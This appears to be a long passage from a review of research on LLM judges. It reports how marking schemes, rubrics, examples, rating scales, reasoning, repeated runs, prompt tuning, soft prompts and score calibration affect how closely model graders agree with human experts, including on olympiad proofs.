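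A stricter rule passed a proof only if all three cheap judges passed it. Of the proofs it passed, 85.5% were good, but it rejected 22% of the good ones. It wrongly passed 45 of the 1,000 proofs, and experts had given 32 of those a 4 or 5. The judges could only give 0, 1, 6 or 7, so they had to give a promising but flawed proof either a passing score or almost no credit.

### Planted errors

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) took correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems and planted errors to match specific deductions in the marking schemes. Most of the errors were logical gaps or misapplied theorems. Two experts independently graded the resulting 48 proofs. Their grades matched exactly on 58% of the proofs and were within a point on 85%, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.76.

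| Judge | Weighted kappa, both materials | Weighted kappa, problem alone | Bias, both materials | Bias, problem alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.40 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.44 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.37 | +1.4 | +1.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.42 | 0.46 | +1.5 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.29 | 0.45 | +1.9 | −0.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.37 | +1.9 | −1.0 |

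Every judge scored below the experts, even though the judges were compared with the grade the two experts agreed on together, which is an easier target. Averaging 16 attempts brought DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 0.69, still below the experts' 0.76.

Most judges without materials were too harsh here, which seems to contradict ProofBench, where they were too generous. But the planted-error proofs were better, with an average grade just under 4, compared with 2.4 in ProofBench. Adding GPT-5's bias to those averages gives a mean score of a little over 3 for both sets. A judge that isn't told what the steps are worth may stay near the middle of the scale, which is too high for the ProofBench proofs and too low for the planted-error ones.

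The last three judges in the table got worse with the materials. Ospanov and colleagues attribute this to such models using the marking scheme as a checklist. One proof set up the wrong graph and then applied a standard result, Hall's theorem, to it. The experts gave the proof 0. Given only the problem, Kimi K2.5 listed six major faults and gave the proof an average of 0.7. Given the scheme as well, it found a graph, a mention of Hall's theorem and a reduction argument, and gave full marks in all 16 attempts.

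Stronger models make a milder version of the same mistake. Gemini 3 Pro deducted points for the wrong graph but gave full credit for later steps that depended on it, and averaged 5.25. On another proof, it treated an algebraic error as a typo and gave 7 every time, whereas the experts gave 5. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader also rewards polished proofs whose central claim is false. It can be too harsh as well, for example by marking down a proof that abandons a failed attempt and starts again, or by deducting twice for a single flaw.

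Voting can't fix errors that a judge repeats. Gemini's 16 attempts all agreed on 38 of the 48 proofs, and a majority vote had almost the same kappa as a single attempt. A method called MABGrader, which has the model write the best case for each grade from 0 to 7 and then rate those cases against the proof, raised Gemini's kappa from 0.45 to 0.63 and cut its bias from +1.4 to +0.3. Ospanov and colleagues tuned the method on the same 48 proofs, so the gain may be smaller on new ones.

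### One proof with a gap

The instructions for planting errors include a worked case from the first problem of USAMO 2025. Given positive integers $k$ and $d$, the task is to prove that for every large enough odd number $n$, every digit of $n^k$ in base $2n$ is greater than $d$. For example, $9^3 = 729$ has the digits 2, 4 and 9 in base 18, because $729 = 2 \times 18^2 + 4 \times 18 + 9$.

The proof counts the digits from the right, starting at $i = 0$, and shows that

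$$a_i = \left\lfloor \frac{n^{k-i} \bmod 2^{i+1}n}{2^i} \right\rfloor$$

Both $n^{k-i}$ and $2^{i+1}n$ are multiples of $n$, so the remainder in the numerator is too. This remainder can't be zero, because $n$ is odd, so it is at least $n$. Each digit is therefore at least $\lfloor n/2^i \rfloor$, which is greater than $d$ once $n$ is larger than $2^{k-1}(d+1)$. The proof ends after applying this to the digits from $i = 0$ to $k-1$.

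The proof never shows that $n^k$ has no other digits in base $2n$. The missing step takes one line: $n^k$ is less than $(2n)^k$, so it has at most $k$ digits. The marking scheme gives one point for the digit formula, three for rewriting it, two for the bound and one for finishing. The last point requires showing that there are at most $k$ digits, so this proof gets 6 out of 7.

A judge without the scheme might consider the missing line obvious and give 7, or call the proof incomplete and give 4 or 5. Mathematics alone can't settle which score is right, because the number of points the line is worth is a convention. This proof was an example for the model that plants errors, so it doesn't show how judges actually score. But o3's low scores for good ProofBench proofs suggest that a judge without the scheme would probably give a score nearer 5 than 6.

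When a proof has a serious gap, the judge is more likely to be too generous. One of o3's own proofs, for a 2022 Putnam problem, relied on an inequality that fails in some cases. As a judge with the reference solution and marking scheme, o3 identified the error and gave 1 point. Without them, it called the proof "essentially correct" and gave 7. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 proofs on which these two versions of the judge differed most, and 80% were polished proofs with a fundamental error. A reference solution shows which step is difficult, so the judge can check whether the proof justifies it.

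### When there is no expert key

Research mathematics has no marking scheme and often no known solution. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on problems written by mathematics faculty in fields such as algebraic geometry and representation theory. For each problem, they selected four correct and five incorrect model-written solutions, after checking both the final answer and the reasoning. The judges scored each solution from 1 to 10 without seeing an answer key.

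The solution that GPT-OSS-120B ranked first was correct 67% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. The model's AUC for telling correct solutions from incorrect ones was 0.71. A mathematician could use its rankings to decide what to read first, but couldn't rely on them to accept a result. The judges were open models, and the best current models may well do better.

Son and colleagues propose testing a solution by giving it to a model as a worked example, asking the model to solve closely related questions with known answers, and counting how often it succeeds. A correct solution should contain a method that also works on the related questions. This test raised GPT-OSS-120B's AUC to 0.80, and its advantage over ordinary judging remained on problems that the model usually failed to solve. However, experts had to write the related questions and their answers, so the method still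 needs an expert answer key, though for easier questions than the one in dispute. It also works best for questions with short answers that a program can check, and many theorems don't have such answers.

### Whether a better solver is a better grader

Current models can prove hard theorems, and being able to solve a problem seems to help them grade other proofs of it when they have no reference solution or marking scheme. On problems where o3's own proofs had earned 2 points or fewer, o3 without these materials scored proofs 1.4 points too high on average. This evidence is confounded, though, because hard problems also get worse proofs, and o3 overrated bad proofs in general.

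The planted-error study gives a reason to doubt that models that solve more problems are better graders. Son and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro at 72% and GPT-5 at 55% on IMProofBench, a test of research-level proof writing, but GPT-5 graded the planted-error proofs better, with or without the materials. With only 48 proofs, the gap in grading could be partly luck.

A reference solution makes a judge's own ability to solve the problem less important. In Grayzel's study, cheap models given a reference solution judged proofs about as well as far more expensive ones. In an earlier 2026 study that he cites, judges had no reference solution, and the cheap ones trailed by about 10% in accuracy. The two studies used different tests, so this comparison is only suggestive.

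In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write olympiad proofs, using GPT-OSS-20B as a judge to grade its attempts with model-written marking schemes. The trained model wrote better proofs than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model from the judge's family. It had first learned from a strong proof-writing model, so its success wasn't due to the grading alone. But the judge's grades were accurate enough for the model to keep improving during training, even though the judge probably couldn't have written many of the proofs itself.

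## Experiments that change only the judge's instructions

The proof-grading experiments gave judges different materials while keeping the same proofs and expert grades. Researchers have tested many other parts of the prompt in the same way. Telling a judge what earns and loses points usually brings its scores closer to people's. Adding worked examples, changing the rating scale or asking for step-by-step reasoning has smaller and less consistent effects.

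A prompt can improve a judge's agreement with people by raising or lowering its scores overall, by changing how it ranks the items, or by reducing random variation between runs. The strict prompt for research papers mostly did the first. That is the least useful of the three, because a sample of expert scores can be used to make the same correction afterwards.

### Stating the criteria

Yamauchi, Yano and Oyamada (2025), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score answers to open-ended tasks from 1 to 5. The full prompt included hand-written criteria for the task and a reference answer, and other versions left out one or both. Each judge scored every answer five times, and the correlations below use the average score.

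| Material in the prompt | Correlation with people, GPT-4o | Correlation with people, Llama 3.1 70B | Alpha across GPT-4o's five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria and reference answer | 0.666 | 0.641 | 0.908 |
| Criteria only | 0.638 | 0.581 | 0.921 |
| Reference answer only | 0.591 | 0.555 | 0.909 |
| Neither | 0.487 | 0.346 | 0.896 |

The criteria mattered more than the reference answer for both judges. Removing both lowered GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments by 0.18, much more than the combined 0.10 from removing each separately, so each can partly make up for the absence of the other. GPT-4o's scores were about equally consistent across repeated runs in all four conditions, so the criteria didn't help by making its scoring less random. Correlation also ignores whether scores are too high or too low overall, so the gain is mainly in how the judge ordered the answers. The published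 table has no confidence intervals, and the smaller differences, such as the 0.028 drop from removing GPT-4o's reference answer, may not be reliable.

Describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five. Someone writing a rubric can therefore probably skip the descriptions of 2, 3 and 4, at least for a judge like GPT-4o.

*Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (Alonso-Carracedo, Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit with newer models and real experts. The study used 1,200 student answers to exam questions that asked for a Linux command and were worth between 0.25 and 1.25 points each. Three experienced instructors independently graded every answer, using a rubric that listed accepted solutions, common mistakes and the deduction for each mistake. Four models then graded the same answers with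 and without that rubric.

| Judge | Spearman's rho, no rubric | Spearman's rho, rubric | Average difference from instructors, no rubric | Average difference from instructors, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 0.811 | 0.877 | −0.057 | −0.014 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.808 | 0.862 | −0.070 | −0.039 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.780 | 0.843 | −0.070 | −0.016 |
| GLM 5 | 0.798 | 0.838 | −0.093 | −0.051 |

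Every judge graded too strictly, but less so with the rubric. The rubric also improved how the judges ranked the answers, raising the rank correlations by 0.04 to 0.07. The margin of error on each increase is below 0.03 if the answers are independent. But the exam had only 16 questions, so the gain could be larger or smaller on another exam.

Two other statistics from the study suggest that most of the improvement came from better ordering. Weighted kappa, which falls if a judge is too strict, rose by between 0.063 and 0.078. The consistency version of the intraclass correlation, which is unaffected by a constant difference in strictness, rose by almost as much, between 0.051 and 0.068.

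Even with the rubric, no judge agreed with the instructors as closely as another instructor would. Gemini's Pearson correlation with the instructors' average was 0.888. The instructors correlated with each other at 0.949, which implies a correlation of about 0.96 between one instructor and the average of the other two. GPT 5.2's mean final grade with the rubric was 5.40 out of 10, nearly matching the instructors' 5.41, but it failed 37.9% of students and the instructors failed 42.5%.

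As with the marking schemes for proofs, the judges had the same rubric as the human graders, so part of the gain comes from knowing the graders' conventions. It's also unclear what changed between the two prompts. Alonso-Carracedo and colleagues say they added the correct answer to the rubric prompt, but their printed template for the other prompt also includes one. If their description is right, the correct answer may have produced some of the gain.

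### Clearer wording

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether making the criteria clearer would help further, using five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They divided each rubric into short clauses and found those on which the judges disagreed most. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote those clauses without using any human ratings.

On the SummEval news summaries, the judges' agreement with one another (alpha) rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval 0.046 to 0.092). Their agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) didn't improve, changing by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021). On HealthBench and a set of rated conversations, neither kind of agreement rose significantly after Han and Kim corrected for multiple comparisons.

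Rewriting the same number of other clauses hardly changed how much the judges agreed with one another, so the method did find wording that they interpreted differently. But the experts had scored the summaries years before the rewriting, so the common interpretation it gave the judges wasn't necessarily the one the experts had used.

On the same summaries, clearer wording made GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite more consistent from run to run, but made Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 less consistent.

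### A few fixed examples

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B score student essays on traits such as organisation and word choice. An edited prompt added background about the assignment and three example essays, one each with high, medium and low scores. On an argumentative assignment, GPT-4o's Kendall's tau with human raters rose significantly on all five traits, by 0.05 to 0.11. Llama's didn't rise on any trait and fell significantly on three. Its tau for word choice, for example, fell from 0.547 to 0.507.

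The edited prompt improved GPT-4o's ranking of the essays, though the experiment can't separate the effect of the examples from that of the background. Llama had started ahead, and GPT-4o's gains mostly brought it level with Llama. A prompt that helps one model can make another worse. More than three examples may work better. For overall essay scores, the original prompt had between 10 and 18 examples, and cutting them to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387, while Llama's tau barely changed.

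In other tests, examples mostly change how strict the judge is. *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges can tell when a chatbot's answer conflicts with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two researchers with backgrounds in human rights, political science and ethics labelled the answers. One prompt listed the relevant principles, and another added four labelled examples. The next table covers three of the four judges and 3,356 answers.

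| Judge | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged, no examples | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged, four examples | Violations missed, no examples | Violations missed, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 252 | 215 | 112 | 129 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 195 | 145 | 198 | 206 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 153 | 135 | 229 | 258 |

With examples in their instructions, all three judges flagged fewer answers, so they produced fewer false positives but missed more violations. Gemini's total errors fell by 42, or 1.3 percentage points, which may be a real improvement. GPT-4o-mini made 20 fewer errors and Grok made 11 more, and both changes are small enough to be chance.

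The fourth judge, a Qatari model called Fanar, had the most room to improve. Excluding the cases it refused to judge, it found only 26% of violations without examples and 45% with them. Raad and colleagues also gave the judges 711 answers that the annotators had called partly acceptable. Without examples, GPT-4o-mini labelled 62% of these as violations and Fanar 9%. The examples narrowed that gap but left the four judges in the same order of leniency.

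### Ten models and three levels of detail

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) ran the broadest of these comparisons, with ten recent reasoning models. The minimal prompt gave only the task and the scale. The medium prompt added fuller instructions and three or four examples. The detailed prompt added scoring principles, a step-by-step procedure, more examples and, for ratings, a description of each score level.

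In the rating task, judges scored about 500 sentences for sentiment (how positive they are) and about 500 others for toxicity. The human raters were non-experts recruited online, and 10 or 15 of them rated each sentence from 1 to 7. As the instructions became more detailed, the judges' alpha with the average human rating stayed at about 0.96 for sentiment and rose from 0.910 to 0.916 and then 0.941 for toxicity.

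The sentiment scores had little room to improve. Judging by how well the raters agreed with each other, one more rater would match the average of the rest at about 0.92 for sentiment and 0.81 for toxicity. With the minimal prompt, the judges already exceeded both figures. A model had also written the sentences to cover a range of sentiment and toxicity, so many of the differences between them were probably obvious.

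For toxicity, the average error fell from 0.68 points with the minimal prompt to 0.50 with the detailed one. The effect of prompt detail on error was statistically significant for toxicity but not for sentiment. The average bias in the toxicity scores fell from 0.21 to 0.12 points, which is too small a change to explain the whole improvement. Without rank correlations or repeated runs, we can't tell how much of the remaining gain came from better ordering and how much from less randomness.

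Vaugrante and Hagendorff conclude that the choice of model matters most. Changing the model moved the average sentiment score by 0.08 points, while changing the scale moved it by 0.06 and changing the prompt by 0.05. For toxicity, the scale had the largest effect, at 0.19 points compared with 0.15 each for the model and the prompt, but this was because of one badly chosen scale. Without that scale, the model had the largest effect, slightly ahead of the prompt. No model was best throughout. On toxicity, GLM-5.3 had the highest agreement in four of the twelve combinations of prompt and scale, but came ninth of ten in two others.

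### Accuracy and leniency

The second task in the same study was to decide whether answers to 600 very hard exam questions were correct, given the official answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff tested 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort as judges. To measure the judges' accuracy, they treated a verdict as correct if at least 90% of the combinations gave it. This settled 553 of the 600 answers, and people decided the other 47.

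These labels guarantee high accuracy. Every judge is right by definition on the 429 answers on which they all agreed, and the judges average at least 90% on another 124. Even if every judge had been wrong about all 47 disputed answers, average accuracy would have been at least 90%. The reported 96.5% therefore mostly measures how much the judges agree with each other. On the answers that people decided, accuracy was 64%.

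The study defines leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong passes. The last two columns below are calculated from the published error counts, out of 12,000 verdicts for each prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Leniency | Wrong passes | Wrong rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 96.6% | 81.3% | 330 | 76 |
| Medium | 96.8% | 73.3% | 283 | 103 |
| Detailed | 96.0% | 52.4% | 249 | 226 |

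Leniency fell by 29 percentage points, but the judges made few errors to begin with, so their pass rate only went from about 2.1 points above the labels to 0.2 points above. The judges' accuracy didn't improve.

Some of the extra rejections may not be mistakes. The detailed prompt told judges to fail an answer if its reasoning contained a critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A judge that followed this instruction would be marked wrong if most of the other judges had passed the answer under less demanding prompts. About 139 of the 226 wrong rejections involved answers on which at least 90% of the combinations agreed. With the detailed prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro's errors on these answers rose from 1 to 44, nearly all of them rejections. The labels can't show whether the model had become too strict or had found bad reasoning that the other judges ignored.

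### The rating scale

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on rating scales. Vaugrante and Hagendorff got the smallest errors with fine-grained scales, whereas Li, Zhao and colleagues, in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the best agreement on a scale from 0 to 5. These are Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results, with all scores converted to the 1–7 range:

| Scale given to the judge | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity | Average bias, toxicity |
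|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7, whole numbers | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3, whole numbers | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1, two decimals | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100, whole numbers | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

Rounding explains most of the advantage of the fine scales. The human reference is an average, so it can be 4.6, but a judge restricted to whole numbers has to say 4 or 5. Even a perfect judge would be off by 0.25 on average. If the judge's other errors are roughly normally distributed with an average size of $e_{fine}$, rounding to whole numbers increases the average error to

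$$e_{whole} = \sqrt{e_{fine}^2 + \frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{1}{12}}$$

This gives about 0.40 for sentiment and 0.60 for toxicity, close to the actual errors of 0.41 and 0.61 on the 1–7 scale. The finer scales therefore let judges express their opinions more precisely, but there is little sign that the opinions themselves were better.

Li and colleagues removed this advantage by allowing fractions on every scale. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from existing test sets on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100. With 150 items, each figure has a margin of error of roughly 0.05. The gap between 0–5 and 0–100 is far too small to show that either is better, and the best scale varied by test set and model.

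The lower figure for 0–10 may be real, but it may reflect the students' ratings more than the models'. Li and colleagues had the students rate everything again on each scale, so the human reference changed along with the prompt. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0–10 than on the other scales. The students agreed slightly less well, mainly because agreement among the six men fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836 on 0–10. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's raters used only the 1–7 scale, so their experiment is a cleaner test of the judge's instructions.

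The scale from −3 to 3 is a poor choice for toxicity because zero suggests "neutral", but a completely harmless sentence should get −3. Judges scored toxicity 0.31 points too high on average, and changing only the scale moved one judge's average by 0.93 points. Detailed prompts reduced the problem by explaining what the numbers meant. The same scale didn't cause this problem for sentiment, which has a neutral midpoint.

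### Step-by-step reasoning and reasoning effort

Asking a judge to reason before it gives a score helps most when the prompt contains little else. In Yamauchi and colleagues' tests, when the prompt included the criteria and a reference answer, GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments was 0.666 with written reasoning and 0.664 without it. When the prompt included neither, reasoning raised the correlation from 0.422 to 0.487.

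Part of the benefit of reasoning seems to come from reducing random variation. With a reference answer but no criteria, a single score's correlation with human judgments was 0.571 with reasoning and 0.507 without. Averaging five scores given without reasoning raised the correlation to 0.570, about the same as one score with reasoning. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that on difficult comparisons, weaker judges became much less consistent without a written explanation, while a few of the best models stayed stable or improved slightly. That study did not measure agreement with experts.

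Asking a judge to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict can also coincide with worse agreement with experts. Han and Kim compared HealthBench's official grading prompt, which asks for an explanation first, with a simpler one that asked only for the verdict. The official prompt's macro F1 against physicians was 0.062 lower (95% confidence interval 0.035 to 0.088). The two prompts differed in other ways, so this doesn't prove that asking for an explanation caused the difference.

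Current models can reason internally regardless of the prompt, and developers can set how much they do. In the exam-question task, lowering the reasoning effort changed average accuracy from 96.5% to 96.4% and leniency from 69.2% to 66.9%, and neither difference was statistically significant. However, the judges had the official answer, so they mostly had to compare two answers. On JudgeBench, where a judge has to work out the answer itself, more effort raised o3-mini's score by ten points.

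Extra reasoning effort may not help with criteria that people interpret differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* repeated its tests on nine sets of human ratings with high reasoning effort, and again with the whole rubric given at once instead of one criterion at a time. In both cases, the judges still tended to make the same mistakes as each other.

### Repeated runs

Averaging several runs of the same prompt reduces random variation. With the full prompt, GPT-4o's correlation with human scores was 0.635 for one score with random sampling turned off and 0.666 for the average of five sampled scores. A majority vote over the same five scores gave 0.647. The average probably did better because it keeps fractions. For example, three 4s and two 5s average to 4.4, while a vote returns 4. Rounding thus limits a single whole-number score much as a coarse scale does.

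Averaging repeated runs helps more when the judge's scores vary more from run to run. The formula used earlier for panels of judges also applies here, with $r_1$ as the correlation of a single run with people and $r_{JJ}$ as the correlation between two runs of the same judge. If $r_{JJ}$ is 0.91, as it was for GPT-4o, five runs raise the correlation with people by about 4%, and further runs could add only another 1%. If $r_{JJ}$ is 0.5, five runs raise it by 29%. Running the judge twice on a small sample can therefore show whether averaging is worth the extra runs.

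Averaging different models partly cancels their biases, while averaging repeated runs of one model leaves its constant bias in place. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that averaging three models with the same prompt and scale reduced the average bias by 28% for sentiment and 19% for toxicity. If the three biases had been independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the reduction would have been about 42%, so the models shared some of their bias.

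## Using expert labels to tune the prompt or calibrate the scores

If experts have already scored some work, a developer can use their scores either to improve a judge's prompt or to adjust the judge's scores afterwards. Adjusting the scores takes less work and reliably corrects a judge that is too strict or too generous, but it usually can't improve how the judge ranks individual items.

### Tuning the prompt

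To tune a prompt, the developer has the judge score items that experts have labelled, then rewrites the prompt to address the disagreements. The judge scores the items again, and the developer keeps the new wording if agreement has improved. After repeating these steps, the developer tests the final prompt on labelled items that were not used in the rewriting, to check whether the improvement carries over to new work.

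*PromptOps* (Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues, 2026) tested five automatic methods for revising a judge's prompt. The tests used streams of 500 chatbot replies from online-shopping conversations, which people had rated from 1 to 5 for bias, toxicity and personalisation. The software revised the prompt up to six times per stream, using only the ratings of earlier replies. One method had GPT-5.4 write twelve new rubrics, then kept whichever of these or the current rubric did best on a labelled batch. Two searched for the most useful examples to include. The other two, GEPA and SIMBA, looked for patterns in the judge's past performance and proposed new instructions or rules.

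After reply 214, Kleinkop and colleagues abruptly changed the mix of human scores. The table compares the judge's average error with that of the unrevised prompt on streams where low scores came first.

| Judge and method | Shortly before the change | Just after the change | End of the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano, new rubrics | 58.0% lower | 12.1% higher | 24.9% lower |
| GPT-5.4-nano, GEPA and then examples | 50.6% lower | 20.5% lower | 27.0% lower |
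| Gemma 4, SIMBA | 58.7% lower | 31.3% lower | 51.0% lower |

Tuning more than halved the error, but much of the gain disappeared when the mix of replies changed, and the new rubrics briefly did worse than the original prompt. Kleinkop and colleagues suspect that the prompts had become too specialised. A prompt can reduce the error on a run of low-rated replies by making the judge harsher, but that harshness increases the error when better replies arrive. The study measured only average error, so it can't show whether tuning also improved the judges' rankings.

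No method was best for both judges. Revising the prompt soon after errors rose generally worked better than following a fixed schedule. With new rubrics, for example, it lowered the average error from 0.53 to 0.47 points. But the software immediately received a human rating for every reply, which few real services could provide.

### A gain measured on ten questions

*Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden, 2026) used far fewer labels. Five researchers in AI for chemistry scored 30 answers from ChatInvent, a drug-discovery assistant at AstraZeneca, for completeness, relevance, clear structure and staying within scope. Twenty of the answers supplied worked examples for the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the other ten were used to test the result. Each of the judge's verdicts earned one point if it matched the experts' and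 half a point if it was one step off on a three-step scale. The average rose from 0.800 to 0.862.

Ten answers judged on four criteria each give 40 verdicts, so the total gain is about 2.5 points. That could be five verdicts each moving one step closer to the experts. Even if no verdict got worse, five changes would all go in the same direction by chance about one time in 16.

The starting figure is also odd. Over all 30 answers, the untuned judge differed from the experts' majority on only 16 of 120 verdicts, always by one step, and that gives a score of 0.93. Either the ten test answers were unusually hard, or the two calculations used different sets of scores.

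On completeness, the judge was stricter than the experts in all seven cases where they differed. In four of these, it deducted marks because a table lacked a column that the instructions required. In two of those four, an expert had noticed the same omission and still called the answer complete. The difference there was how much the omission should count, which a few examples could plausibly teach. With examples, the disagreements fell from seven to five, although this count seems to include the answers used as examples.

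### Overfitting to a few items or a few experts

A tuned prompt overfits when it captures quirks of the labelled sample that don't apply to other work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a code-quality judge that was tuned on 10 cases and ended up fitting those cases instead of human judgement in general. Six more rounds of calibration did not fix the judge.

Testing on held-out items can reveal this kind of overfitting, but it can't reveal overfitting to particular experts if the same experts labelled both sets. One of Granqvist and colleagues' five experts marked only one of the 30 answers as falling short of the assistant's intended scope, while another marked 13. A prompt tuned to either expert's labels would do well on held-out labels from that expert and badly on the other's. Testing for this requires labels from experts who had no part in the tuning.

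Even with a larger sample, tuning the prompt may not remove a simple bias. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), the researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 540 texts that they had labelled themselves and labelled another 108 to check the result. With the final prompt, two judges still scored fluency 0.50 and 0.72 points too low on average. An error like that is easier to correct by adjusting the scores than by rewording the prompt.

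### Prompts made of numbers

A language model converts the text of a prompt into lists of numbers before processing it. A soft prompt adds lists that don't correspond to any words. In *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of LLM Judges to Human Annotation Policy*, Janusko, Kleinkop and colleagues (2026) placed 32 of these lists before the written prompt and adjusted them, without changing the model itself, until the judge's scores came as close as possible to human ratings. They trained on 9,615 labelled chatbot replies and tested on 1,941 others.

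The soft prompts raised agreement for all four small open models on all three criteria, but some had started very low. On toxicity, Llama 3.1 8B had a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.54 with a short rubric. Reversing its scores would have raised this to 0.39, so it had partly reversed the scale. The full guidelines written for the human raters raised alpha to 0.64, and a soft prompt with the short rubric raised it to about 0.75. Much of the improvement therefore came from using the scale correctly, which ordinary instructions could also achieve, and the soft prompt added a smaller gain.

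On every criterion, the best of the tuned judges, Qwen 3.5 9B, agreed with people more closely than GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.6 Terra did. The comparison was unequal, because the two GPT models had only the short rubric and no labelled examples. Training transferred only partly to short texts from another toxicity dataset, where the tuned Qwen model reached an alpha of 0.62 and the tuned Llama 8B model reached 0.41. Janusko and colleagues advise treating a soft prompt as specific to one judge and one task.

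### What a judge registers but doesn't report

If a judge can go from −0.54 to 0.75 without any change to the model, it may already have been able to distinguish good work from bad but scored it wrongly. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* tests this idea more directly. Two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, scored the SummEval news summaries, and the researchers recorded each model's internal activity just before it gave a score. They broke the activity into features and kept the few dozen that were more common in summaries that experts had rated highly, or in those they had rated poorly. They then used 1,280 summaries to train simple predictors, called probes, to predict the experts' scores from those features.

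On 320 other summaries, the probes agreed more closely with the experts than the judges' stated scores did in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. For relevance, the gains for both judges were within the margin of error.

Some of the probes' advantage may come from having learned how generous the experts were (see the section on fiction). To check this, the researchers also fitted the judges' own output to the same 1,280 expert scores. These are the results for fluency, where the stated scores were worst.

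| Basis of the prediction | Alpha with experts, Gemma 3 | Alpha with experts, Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated score | −0.419 | −0.106 |
| Judge's score before rounding, fitted to the experts' scale | 0.286 | 0.293 |
| Judge's probabilities for all five scores, fitted | 0.380 | 0.392 |
| Internal activity | 0.558 | 0.600 |

On fluency, fitting the judge's score to the experts' scale closed 72% of the gap between the stated score and the probe for Gemma, and 57% for Qwen, so most of the gap came from how the judges used the scale. The experts' median score was 5 for 86% of the summaries, while the judges gave much lower scores. The judges' unrounded scores still agreed somewhat with the experts' on which summaries were more fluent, with a Kendall's tau of 0.25 for Gemma and 0.30 for Qwen.

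The rest of the gap involves information that the judge's output omits or reflects poorly. This matters more for coherence, where the stated scores were already reasonable. The probes raised alpha from 0.50 to 0.68 for Gemma and from 0.59 to 0.68 for Qwen. A single expert's alpha against the median of the other two averaged 0.60, but the probes had an easier target, the median of all three.

These results suggest that some of the disagreement between a judge and experts arises when the judge turns its assessment into a score. They don't show that the judge uses these features when it chooses that score. The probes also learned the preferences of the same three experts who provided the test scores, and the training and test summaries came from the same 16 systems. Reading a model's internal activity requires access to its weights, so users of most commercial judges can't do it.

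### Adjusting the scores

Score calibration works with any judge because it needs only the scores. The simplest method subtracts the judge's average error from each score. Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases as the judge's score rises and comes as close as possible to the experts' scores. For example, it might turn every 6 into a 5.2 and every 7 into a 6.8.

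If an adjustment $f$ is strictly increasing, then for any two items $A$ and $B$,

$$s_A > s_B \;\Rightarrow\; f(s_A) > f(s_B)$$

Every item keeps its rank, so Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau stay the same. Isotonic regression can give two different scores the same new value, and the resulting ties may change the coefficients a little, but it never moves an item above one the judge scored higher.

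*Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) tested 17 calibration methods, and 14 of them significantly reduced the judge's error. The median rank correlations with human scores stayed at 0.494 for rho and 0.450 for tau, even though some of the methods could have changed the order. Calibration therefore doesn't help a developer who wants a judge to pick the best of several answers to the same question, as *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) points out.

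Correcting a judge's average score can make its scores worse in other ways. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), three model judges scored diagnoses more strictly than expert panels did. The study used isotonic regression to fit the judges' scores to 300 panel scores of models' diagnoses and 30 of diagnoses made on the ward. This removed the average difference, but scores were capped at 5, so raising the lower ones squeezed the scores closer together. On the SummEval summaries, isotonic regression helped with fluency, but on the other criteria it lowered alpha in five of six cases. For Qwen's relevance scores, alpha fell from 0.52 to 0.30.

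Calibration that keeps individual answers in the same order can still change the order of systems' average scores. Suppose system A's two answers score 6 and 6, and system B's score 2 and 9. System A leads with an average of 6 against 5.5. If calibration lowers each 6 to a 4 and leaves the 2 and the 9 alone, the answers stay in the same order, but system B now leads by 5.5 to 4. Only a straight-line adjustment is certain to preserve the order of the averages.

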